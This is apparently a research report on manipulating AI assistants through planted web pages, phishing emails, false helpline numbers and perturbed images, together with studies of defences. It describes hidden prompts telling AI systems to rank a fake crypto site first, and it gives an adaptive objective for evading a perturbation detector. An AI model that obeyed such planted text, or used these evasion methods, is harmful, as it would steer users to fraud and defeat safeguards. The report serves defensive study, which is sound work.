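The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first, a direct attempt to send honest users to a malicious site. Zscaler asked the 26 models which addresses they trusted, and two accepted the fake one. GPT-5.4 did so when it saw the fake site among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the fake site alone. No model accepted it when the real DeBank site was also available, so a search that returns both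 sites would protect the user better than one that returns only the fake.

Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", although it ran them in its own closed environment. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says the two campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's report documents none.

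The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media, none matched the small amount the page requested. Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier schemes. The wallet's records don't rule out that an agent paid, because they would not include card payments. The page also displayed its payment options to human developers, so a matching payment would not prove that an agent had made it.

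Other criminals have hidden instructions in email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. Each message contained an ordinary lure, a password-protected attachment that would lead to malware or stolen login details, and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent.

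This could make phishing more effective even if the assistant has no tools. People have learned to distrust strange emails, but they may trust their assistant's list of urgent tasks. In another example from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino's article mentions no case in which an assistant followed the instructions.

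*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and demanded about $88,000 for fake invoices. They also contained instructions for AI systems, written in invisible characters. The fraud did not depend on these instructions, because a recipient could fall for the visible invoice without using an assistant. Hidden text takes almost no effort to add, so attackers may include it even if it rarely works.

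### What text searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their phrase search misses wording they didn't expect and most languages other than English. It also misses pages that show an injection only to AI agents and harmless content to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Phrase searches can also overcount. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar search on GitHub, 116 of the 123 candidates left after a first filter were false positives, many of them discussions or tests of prompt injection.

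They therefore searched for hidden text of any kind and had language models sort it, but the models' labels were often wrong too. Human reviewers confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items that a model had labelled as attacks, and found 11 more attacks among the items it had put in a different category. A count of prompt injections that relies on automatic labels alone could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

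None of these searches would find a plain false statement, such as a wrong helpline number or a fake recommendation in a forum. Such attempts do occur. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their work on deep-research agents, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that bad actors were already trying to influence AI answers in this way. The moderators gave no number, but bad advice about supplements can injure people.

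Social media is mostly missing as well. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid crawlers, which excludes most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google says researchers have seen injections on social media and that it will cover them in a separate study. This gap is particularly serious for images, because an altered photo would probably spread on these platforms.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a computed perturbation used against an assistant's users outside research. The counts and vendor reports above contain none, but they covered only text, so they could hardly have found one. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, of which only one was in an image tag, and it was ordinary text in the image's written description. Nobody has published a comparable count of instructions written inside pictures.

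Experience in a neighbouring field suggests that such attacks are rare. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, the calculation behind most perturbations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, explaining that attackers normally have no access to the detector's internals and that simpler methods are more practical.

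The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the weights of open vision-language models are public and attackers can use them. The availability of easier methods probably deters attackers more than lack of access to weights. A company that wants to influence recommendations can install a plugin today, while a perturbation takes expertise and computing time and may fail on the victim's model.

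To look for perturbed images, researchers would have to run many pictures through the models an attacker might target. They could compare a model's answers for each picture and for a slightly blurred or recompressed copy, because such processing often weakens a perturbation. This might reveal a street photo that produces a password message, but it would probably miss a photo with a delayed recommendation, like those of Schlarmann and Hein, unless the researchers happened to ask about the attacker's topic.

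## Reported victims and studies of whether users notice

The clearest reports of people losing money after trusting an AI answer involve fake customer-service numbers. This fraud is older than AI search. Royal Caribbean Blog's *Royal Caribbean cruiser warns passengers about new phone scam* (2024) describes a passenger who was nearly defrauded by an impostor after calling a supposed Royal Caribbean number she found on Google. She warned others on Facebook in December 2024. The article doesn't mention an AI answer, but similar numbers have since appeared in AI answers.

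### A helpline for a cruise line

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle to his cruise ship. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes what happened:

1. Rivlin looked for a customer-service number in Royal Caribbean's app and didn't find one.
2. He searched Google and called a number that, he says, the AI Overview highlighted.
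3. The person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points of the shuttles in Venice and had persuasive explanations for the fees.
4. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details, although an unfamiliar company name on the charge made him suspicious.
5. Two bogus charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got his money back.

The evidence for what Google showed Rivlin is his own account, but the newspaper's reporter and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found support for it. Google and ChatGPT both gave them the same number he got, but as a helpline for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess.

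Google told the newspaper that AI Overviews direct people to official contact details for common types of searches. It said it had acted on several of the reporter's examples and was working on rarer queries. In a later statement to WIRED, quoted by Moneywise, Google called its anti-spam protections "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews.

The problem persisted in October 2026. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, writes that she regularly helps travellers who lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended. Her experience is compatible with Google's statement, because even if 99.9% of ten million helpline searches gave the right number, ten thousand searches would still give a wrong one.

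One of her cases shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI answer was responsible. Marcia Hannon had to change flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The airline's number on their tickets was disconnected, and its chat service had 47 people ahead of her. She called a number that Google displayed, which may have been in an AI answer or an ordinary search result. The supposed agent had her sign a card authorisation, and an online marketplace with no connection to the airline charged her card $4,500. American Express flagged the charge as suspicious before processing it.

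In both cases, the card company prevented or reversed the loss. Couch-Friedman says that refunds for such fraud are becoming less frequent.

#### Campaigns behind the numbers

Scammers spread their phone numbers across many websites. Gizmodo, citing the security company Aurascape, reports that these include trusted sites, such as those of governments and universities. Couch-Friedman describes criminals who hack such sites and add PDF files that the administrators don't notice.

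Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) covers a study by three Israeli security researchers, who found active campaigns against 374 brands, including airlines, banks and travel platforms. When the researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary. Because of that variation, a single failed retest is weak evidence that users are no longer at risk.

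The figure of 374 is the number of brands targeted, not the number of victims. The number of victims would be hard to establish even with good records, because some of these call centres do what the caller asked but charge far more than the official price. A customer who gets the new flight may never find out that the airline had nothing to do with the call. Rivlin and Hannon noticed because of strange charges, so the known cases probably leave out the more successful frauds.

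### Planted or invented?

An assistant can give a wrong number without having been attacked. The model may have made up the digits or copied a genuine number that serves another purpose.

Tech Edition (2025) describes an answer that may combine more than one of these causes. Swiggy, an Indian food-delivery company, has no customer phone line and warns about fake numbers on its website. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search, still listed several numbers. One was Swiggy's line for new business partners, which the assistant had probably taken from a real page and misinterpreted. Two others weren't in any official directory. A misled customer had complained about one of the numbers, which suggests fraud but doesn't show how the number got into the answer.

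Who answers a phone number can help distinguish a scam from an invented number, which will usually reach nobody or a stranger who doesn't know the reason for the call. Rivlin reached someone who was ready to pose as a Royal Caribbean agent. By contrast, Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, found that the numbers listed online for an oil storage company belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. A thief gains nothing by sending callers to a caterer, so these numbers look more like careless filler than an attempt to steal. They still did some harm. Elliott, an investigative reporter, briefly thought he had missed something major, and eventually traced the confusion to a real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable answers about it.

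A page that paired the number with the company's name before the assistant did is better evidence. A later page may have copied the number from an AI answer. In Rivlin's case, such earlier pages existed. OpenAI told The Washington Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced with the bogus number appeared to be gone. Together with the reporter's searches, this makes a planted number by far the most likely explanation. Such evidence can disappear quickly, so saving the answer and its sources would help a user prove the cause later.

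A model may still have invented a web address that leads to a working scam. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a 2025 test in which models suggested 97 domains for brands' login pages. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or empty. A criminal could register one of the unregistered domains and wait for the model to send visitors there, without planting a page for the model to read.

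### Links to live phishing pages

A year later, Netcraft found assistants linking to sites that criminals were already using. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a June 2026 test in which the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained malicious links. Perplexity returned the most.

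In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. In another, an assistant recommended a fake shop when Netcraft asked for the official website of the American department-store chain Kohl's.

These links almost certainly came from the web, because a model is unlikely to generate the address of an existing phishing page by chance. It is less clear whether the criminals were targeting assistants. Netcraft thinks scammers are optimising their pages for AI search, but an ordinary phishing page written for people can also appear in the results that an assistant reads. The danger to the user is the same either way, but the difference matters when counting third-party content attacks, because the publisher may have done nothing to influence the assistant.

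The 2025 figure of 34% wrong domains and the 2026 figure of 1.7% malicious answers are not directly comparable, because the first includes every domain the brand did not own, even an empty one, while the second includes only answers with a malicious link. Of the 20,706 links in the 2026 test, 0.28% were malicious, a lower share than for answers because each answer contained about seven links on average. Users don't pick links at random, however, and in the Copilot example the phishing page came first.

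Netcraft, whose business is protecting brands from such sites, chose the questions. Its test measured what the assistants returned and involved no users, so it can't show how many people would have typed in a password.

### When the answer confirms a lie

Some people search because they already suspect something. In August 2026, American prosecutors charged two men with defrauding women of about $1.3 million through fake investments. One of the men allegedly posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon's *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026) reports 26 identified victims. Both men are presumed innocent.

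According to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online. Because of his false posts on social media, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he played for the 49ers. He also used a false AI answer in the alleged fraud by sharing a screenshot of an AI Overview that called him a 49ers receiver.

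WSB-TV's *Man posing as NFL player may have dozens more catfishing victims* (2026) reports 35 more potential victims. It also reports that the suspects used AI to manipulate Google's results, but in the court documents, investigators describe ordinary false posts that search engines and AI systems then repeated. The investigators' account is closer to the evidence, and the method it describes requires no technical skill from the person posting.

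The $1.3 million does not measure how much the women lost because of the AI answers. The alleged scheme began in February 2022, about two years before Google introduced AI Overviews, and also relied on romantic relationships, fake bank balances and video calls with a supposed financial adviser. The answers may have reassured some women when they might otherwise have stopped paying, but the court passage gives no number.

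One woman did see through the story by checking the team's roster, according to TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026). The man couldn't add himself to the roster, though he could post whatever he liked on his own accounts.

*Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, published by the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ, describes how one of its writers tried to verify the sender of a suspicious email. AI Overviews confirmed the address as legitimate. A planted page may have caused that answer, or the model may have been wrong on its own. In either case, a cautious user did roughly what the usual advice recommends and ended up trusting the scam more.

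### How often people open the sources

Assistants usually link to some of their sources, but users seldom use these links to check an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing in March 2025 of 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that recorded the addresses they visited. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary.

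| What users did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The figures record what people did, so they are more reliable than asking people whether they check. But they do not prove that summaries cause people to click less. Google showed summaries more often for long searches and for questions, and people asking a quick question may need fewer links anyway. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and some results may have changed by then. It collected at most three of each summary's sources, so it could have missed clicks on others.

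*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same rate of about 1%, but it also uses one month of browsing by 900 Americans, apparently the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

Low click rates don't measure belief either. A user who doesn't click may have ignored the summary or already known the answer. Someone who reads a helpline number and dials it would also appear in Pew's data as not clicking. The average covers every kind of search, and people might check more carefully before paying a bill than when looking up a fact about a film. Globes writes that 92% of users accept AI answers without verifying them, but it names no study, so the figure is weak evidence.

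Opening the source would help more against an invented answer than a planted one. The linked page will not contain a number that the model made up, but it will contain one that a scammer planted there, perhaps on a university's genuine website. Government sites made up 6% of the sources in the AI summaries that Pew examined, compared with 2% in ordinary results, so hacking one may be a particularly effective way to reach assistants. To check an answer, a user needs a source that the scammer does not control, such as the team's roster or the number printed on a bank card.

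### Decisions with a mistaken assistant

Experiments can show what people do with a wrong answer, because researchers know which answers are wrong. An early example is *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023). They randomly assigned people to research and compare products using either a search assistant based on a language model or a traditional search engine.

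People with the assistant finished faster and were more satisfied than people with the search engine. They chose about as accurately when the assistant's information was right, but when it was wrong they tended to rely on it and made worse decisions. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites two randomised experiments, apparently the same ones, in which the assistant halved the time people spent on a task and reduced the number of searches.

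The time saved and the extra mistakes may both come from making fewer searches, since someone who searches several times sees more pages and has more chances to notice that one of them disagrees. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted doubtful information in the assistant's answers, and people then spotted errors much more often. This suggests that many of them could catch a mistake but had no particular reason to look for one.

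The assistant in these experiments made its own mistakes, which nobody had designed to deceive. An attacker can choose a claim that is hard to check and word it convincingly, so people would probably be more likely to accept it. On the other hand, study participants don't lose their own money if they pick the wrong product. Rivlin had more at stake and asked critical questions, but he still paid.

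*The Rise of AI Search* also cites a large experiment in which reference links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search results, even when the references were wrong or invented. Given Pew's 1%, users may trust an answer more because of sources they will not open.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tests effects on opinions instead of factual choices. The researchers varied whether people saw an AI summary, where it appeared and how it framed the issue, and found that summaries influenced attitudes. The result is relevant to slanted answers like those Zhang and colleagues produced with altered pictures. But participants did not conduct their own searches, and a change of attitude just after reading a page may not last. The researchers call for studies in which people search for something they want to know.

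None of these experiments used an answer that a third party had manipulated. Their results make it plausible that users would believe such an answer, and give no reason to expect users to be especially good at detecting the manipulation. How often people fall for a planted helpline number or an altered photo is still unknown.

### Can people see the perturbation?

Researchers often describe changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible, but no published study appears to have tested whether people notice changes of 1/255, 4/255 or 8/255 in the pictures used to attack assistants.

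Judging by the numbers alone, most people probably can't see a change of 1/255. At 4/255, a colour value can move by 1.6% of its range, and at 8/255 by 3.1%. Whether that is visible depends on the picture. Faint noise disappears in leaves or gravel but may show as a texture in a clear sky, especially on a good screen or when the viewer zooms in.

Related work suggests that people are more sensitive to such changes than the word "imperceptible" implies. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of photos altered to fool image classifiers and asked, for example, which photo looked more like a cat. People picked the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than two steps out of 255.

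The participants had two pictures to compare and a question that directed their attention to the difference. A user who saves a landmark photo from social media has no original to compare it with and no such prompt. Most people would also attribute slight noise to compression, which is common in online photos. So even if viewers could reliably tell an altered photo from its original at 8/255, few might suspect an attack. This is a guess about behaviour, but it would be easy to test.

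Users are probably more likely to notice the attack from an odd answer than from the picture, but nobody has tested that on users either. Four people reviewed replies for the Visual Memory Injection paper, but they were checking its scoring rather than deciding whether to buy the stock, so their ratings do not show that the attack would deceive anyone.

### Measured and assumed steps

A planted claim harms a user only after several steps occur in sequence. The evidence for each step differs greatly between false information on web pages and computed changes to images.

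| Step | False information on web pages | Computed perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes it | Observed many times | No confirmed case outside research |
| An assistant takes it in | Measured in tests of released products | Researchers supplied the pictures |
| The answer reflects it | Measured in tests of released products | Measured, mostly on open models |
| The user believes the answer | A few victims' accounts, and experiments with other kinds of error | Assumed |
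| The user acts on it and loses something | A few victims' accounts | Assumed |

Phishing emails with hidden text and biased "Summarize with AI" buttons fall between the two columns, with real attempts but no confirmed victim.

The missing data in the lower rows can change an estimate of harm more than any uncertainty about the models. Suppose a million people ask an assistant how to log in to their bank, and 1.7% of them, or 17,000, get an answer containing a phishing link, as in Netcraft's test. If 1% of those people click the link and a tenth of those who click enter their password, 17 people lose it. If 20% click, 340 do. We can't use Pew's click rate to choose between these estimates, because people who ask for a login page want a link to click, and most of Pew's users did not.

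## Trials of defences

Developers can try to stop an attack from a planted picture or page before the model reads it, during reading, or after the model answers. At any of these stages, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the defence works if the attacker in the test knew nothing about it.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. But defenders usually tested with a fixed set of old attacks, or with weak automated searches that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks tuned to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

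Refining attack text on the target model can matter even when the model has no special defence. If Chen and colleagues had tested Claude Opus 4.7 only with text reused from earlier successes, they would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about eight.

A detector that gives every picture x a suspicion score D(x) is a simple example of something an attacker can adapt to. An attacker with a copy of the detector can add its score to the quantity that the search tries to make small:

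minimise − log p(t | x + δ, z) + λ × D(x + δ)

The first term is the loss for the target sentence t, as before, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The same pixel changes must now both produce t and avoid detection, so the attack may need a larger perturbation budget or may fail more often. Even a detector that attackers can beat is useful if beating it requires clearly visible changes.

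Adaptive tests can also give false comfort if the search is too weak, as the shortest searches on OpenFlamingo were.

### Encoders trained on attacked pictures

The best-known defence against computed perturbations comes from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. CLIP is the encoder in OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, and the attacks work because a tiny pixel change greatly alters the numbers it passes to the language model. The researchers retrained it to keep those numbers stable. For each training photo x, a search finds the allowed change δ that moves the encoder's output furthest. Training then adjusts the new encoder f to reduce that worst case:

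minimise the largest value of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here f₀ is the original encoder. The new encoder learns to produce roughly the same output for an altered photo as f₀ does for the clean one, so the existing language model can use the new encoder without being retrained.

In tests on LLaVA, the researchers trained the encoder to resist image changes of up to 4/255, and could then no longer force chosen captions with changes of that size. The test was adaptive, because their attacks used the new encoder's weights. After the training, the model described unaltered pictures somewhat less well. Each training step also includes an attack, so if that attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times the usual compute.

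Recent attacks on commercial models mostly use pixel changes of up to 16/255, far more than the tests of robust encoders allowed. A robust encoder must still read legible text, so it does not stop an instruction written into the image. Newer models such as Qwen3-VL have different encoders, and their developers would have to repeat the training.

### Recompressed and blurred pictures

Recompression takes very little compute and needs no access to the model. It weakens some perturbations, but not reliably. The photos that Shi and colleagues altered usually still triggered the safety filter after ordinary JPEG compression.

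Chen and colleagues tried two such treatments on their finished attack images, which contain written text instead of a perturbation. Saving the images as low-quality JPEGs reduced the rate of exact tool calls from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 24% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halving their resolution and then scaling them back up reduced the rates to 4%, 25% and 57% respectively.

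The 4% comes from a test with text that the researchers had refined for sharp pictures. An attacker who expected the blur could use larger letters, although a person would notice them more easily. Blur also removes detail that honest users need, such as the small print on a receipt. Chen and colleagues report only attack rates for this defence, not its effect on ordinary answers.

Resizing can even help an attacker, as the image-scaling attacks showed.

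### A detector for altered pictures

A product can also try to detect altered pictures and reject them. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests that require no training.

One test uses only the pixels. It splits the picture into coarse patterns, such as a smooth sky, and fine ones, such as the texture of gravel, then measures how the energy is distributed between them. A perturbation can change this distribution.

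The other test uses the model's own encoder. The detector makes 50 copies of the picture, hides a random 99% of each copy, and compares the average encoding of these copies with the encoding of the full picture. The difference between the two encodings tends to have a different size and direction in altered pictures than in clean ones. The detector compares this difference with the average for 32 known attack pictures. For injection attacks, this test makes up 80% of the final score.

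Zhong and colleagues tested the detector on LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision with 300 pictures made using the slanting method of Zhang and colleagues. Its average AUROC was about 95 on both models. AUROC is the percentage chance that the detector scores a random attack picture higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50. On LLaVA-1.6, the pixel test alone scored about 87.

The researchers used only 25 harmless pictures and paired each with 20 questions. The detector does not use the questions, so the extra pairs add no evidence about false alarms. One false alarm in 25 pictures is a rate of 4%, and even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The researchers also chose the weights of the two tests by comparing results, and the best weights differed between injection and jailbreak pictures. A product's developers would not know in advance which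 kind it would receive.

The paper reports no attack designed to evade the detector. The detector needs about 50 extra encoder runs per image, which is manageable for one upload but adds up to a lot of computation for an agent that reads thousands of images.

### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. In Common Crawl, about 8 pages in a million contained an injection. At that rate, a detector that catches 99% of these pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise more than 100 false alarms for every correct one.

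| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 8 | 7.92 |
| Harmless | 999,992 | about 1,000 |

The share of correct alarms is 7.92 / (7.92 + 1,000), or about 0.8%. A browser that blocked every flagged page would block about 126 harmless pages for each page with an injection. Many of the counted injections were pranks or protests against scraping, so the share of alarms about attacks on users would be lower.

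For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 8 per million. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a developer would need to test about 375,000 harmless pages, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

The same detector would be valuable to a recruiter. If 1% of résumés contain hidden instructions, then 10,000 in a million do. The detector would flag 9,900 of these and 990 harmless résumés, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. Developers should therefore test detectors on the kind of material their product reads, with a realistic proportion of attacks.

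The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does next. Blocking a legitimate page or wrongly accusing its publisher does significant harm, but a second, more careful check uses few resources and can run a thousand times more often than necessary without anyone noticing.

### Telling the model what is data

Developers can also leave the content unchanged and tell the model not to obey it. Chen and colleagues tried two warnings in the developer's instructions and three methods that use a separate model, GPT-5-mini, to read the text in the picture. The main model also received the picture in every case. The table shows how often the exact tool call still happened.

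| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning that text in images is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the picture | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

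The warning about tools almost stopped the attack on Claude, but on GPT-5.5 the attack still worked nearly as often as before. This happened even though the warning includes the attack's typical opening words as an example and the attack had not been tuned to the warning. A warning that protects one model may therefore not protect another.

Removing suspected injections from the extracted text was less effective than keeping them and labelling everything as untrusted, probably because the removed instructions were still in the image. Repeating them under a clear label may have helped the model recognise them as part of the document.

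No defence in this comparison reduced the attack's success to near zero on all three models. Even the lowest figures are only weak evidence that a defence works, because the researchers did not tune the attack to any of the defences.

A product can keep information about a web page's structure instead of reducing the page to plain text. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, this made models less likely to follow real injections.

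#### Training

Labels work better if the model has learnt what they mean. Google calls its version of this training "model hardening". Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated searches, outside researchers and public reports. It then generates many variants of each attack and uses them to train Gemini to carry out the user's request and ignore the planted one. It also retrains its separate detection models on these variants and sets some aside for testing.

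Testing on held-back variants of known attacks shows whether a model has learnt more than the exact wording of its training examples, but not whether it would resist a new kind of attack. Gavish reports that hardening reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates.

#### Signals inside the model

A model may follow injected instructions even when its internal computations contain signs of the attack. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of injected text in the numbers that eight open models compute before writing their first word. They trained a probe, a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to separate attacked from clean inputs. The models ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and the tasks came from AgentDojo,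 a collection of simulated office jobs with planted instructions.

The probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, where 1 is perfect, on attacks, tasks and developer instructions they had not seen in training. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the layer of each model that did best on this same test. The result is still strong, and probes trained on English tasks also worked on Chinese ones.

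Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score is high, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder not to follow injected instructions. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. It also interfered less with ordinary tasks than the other methods they compared. A false alarm adds only a few words of reasoning, so the design is well suited to settings where attacks are rare.

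The researchers tried two attacks that they call adaptive. In one, a language model kept rewriting the planted text until it hijacked the agent. In the other, they added an instruction not to represent the attack internally. The probes still worked almost perfectly in most cases, and the lowest AUROC was 0.956. But the rewriting search was rewarded for hijacking the agent, not for fooling the probe. An attacker with the weights of an open model could include the probe's score in the search, and these results do not show how well the probe would work against such a search.

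Outsiders cannot see the internal activations of closed models. But a probe on the small Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' conversations as probes on those models did. A company could therefore run a small open model alongside a commercial one as a guard.

### Checks outside the model

A program outside the model can enforce a rule even when the model obeys the attacker. Google combines several such rules with its trained defences. According to Gavish, they include asking the user for confirmation, sanitising web addresses and restricting which tools an assistant may use one after another. The last of these could, for example, stop an assistant from sending an email right after reading a stranger's message. Google manages the rules centrally and can change them much faster than it can retrain a model.

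Google measures a change to its defences by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the change. This is a good way to find out what one layer contributes, but without published figures, outsiders can't tell how much any of these layers helps.

Layered defences can miss the same attacks, so combining them helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent. But a text classifier, a second language model and a hardened assistant may all look for instructions. A page with a false helpline number contains none, so it would get past all three.

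#### Confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends that text in a picture should never start sensitive tool calls, such as those in the calendar theft, without the user's explicit approval. The approval request has to show what will happen, including where the data will go. A question such as "Continue with your task?" would not help much.

Asking users to confirm actions takes their time, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. Confirmation works best for rare and serious actions such as payments. It offers no protection when third-party content makes the assistant give a misleading answer and the user acts on it by making the payment by phone.

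#### Previews and links

Trail of Bits recommends that products that shrink or otherwise transform an upload show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. This would expose text that appears only in the shrunken image, but not an invisible perturbation. It also depends on somebody looking, which is unlikely when an agent processes a folder of images overnight.

A link check can remove or disable a dangerous address before the user clicks it. Checking against a list of known phishing sites takes little work but misses new ones. For a login page, the product could instead compare the address with the brand's official domain. This would catch a new site with a similar name, but it requires a reliable list of official domains. The comparison would still miss a scam on a hacked page of a trusted site if the product treats that site as safe.

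#### Memory

Limits on memory are meant to counter attacks that take effect in later conversations. If an assistant asks before saving a preference, a user who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button has a chance to notice that the company behind it is trying to be remembered as a "trusted source". A list of saved memories that shows where each came from would help the user delete the entry later.

Removing old images from the model's input could stop delayed recommendations, but users would have to upload an image again to ask a follow-up question about it. An agent that can write to its own configuration files, such as OpenClaw, needs a stricter rule, because it later treats anything an attacker puts there as having the authority of the developer's instructions.

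### What developers' own tests measure

Developers now publish injection results for new models, but they use different attackers and count successes differently.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | One attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 78.6% | Success by the 200th attempt |
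| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% | Success by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% | Success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% | 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content read by agents | 3.77% | Average over attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Content read by agents | 2.94% | Average over attempts |

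The results for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder, and those for GPT-5.6 from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but most attacks succeeded in another, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden. The graphical interface is the closest of these settings to a test of text in images, because agents that operate a screen usually read screenshots.

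Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if each attempt were independent. With a 17.8% success rate per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed in 98% of cases, but in the test, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in only 78.6%. Evidently, every attack failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. The safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%, a real improvement, but they did not protect against an attacker willing to keep trying.

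The 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 aren't comparable, because the first is an average over attempts and the second is the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts worked. TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the instruction came from the user. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, generated these attacks. The failure rate for attacks planted in third-party content was about 75 times higher, though the two tests used different attacks.

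Rankings also change between tests. Luna had the lowest rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, but in Nakibly and Babo's test with real GitHub attacks, it was the only one of five models to carry out any.

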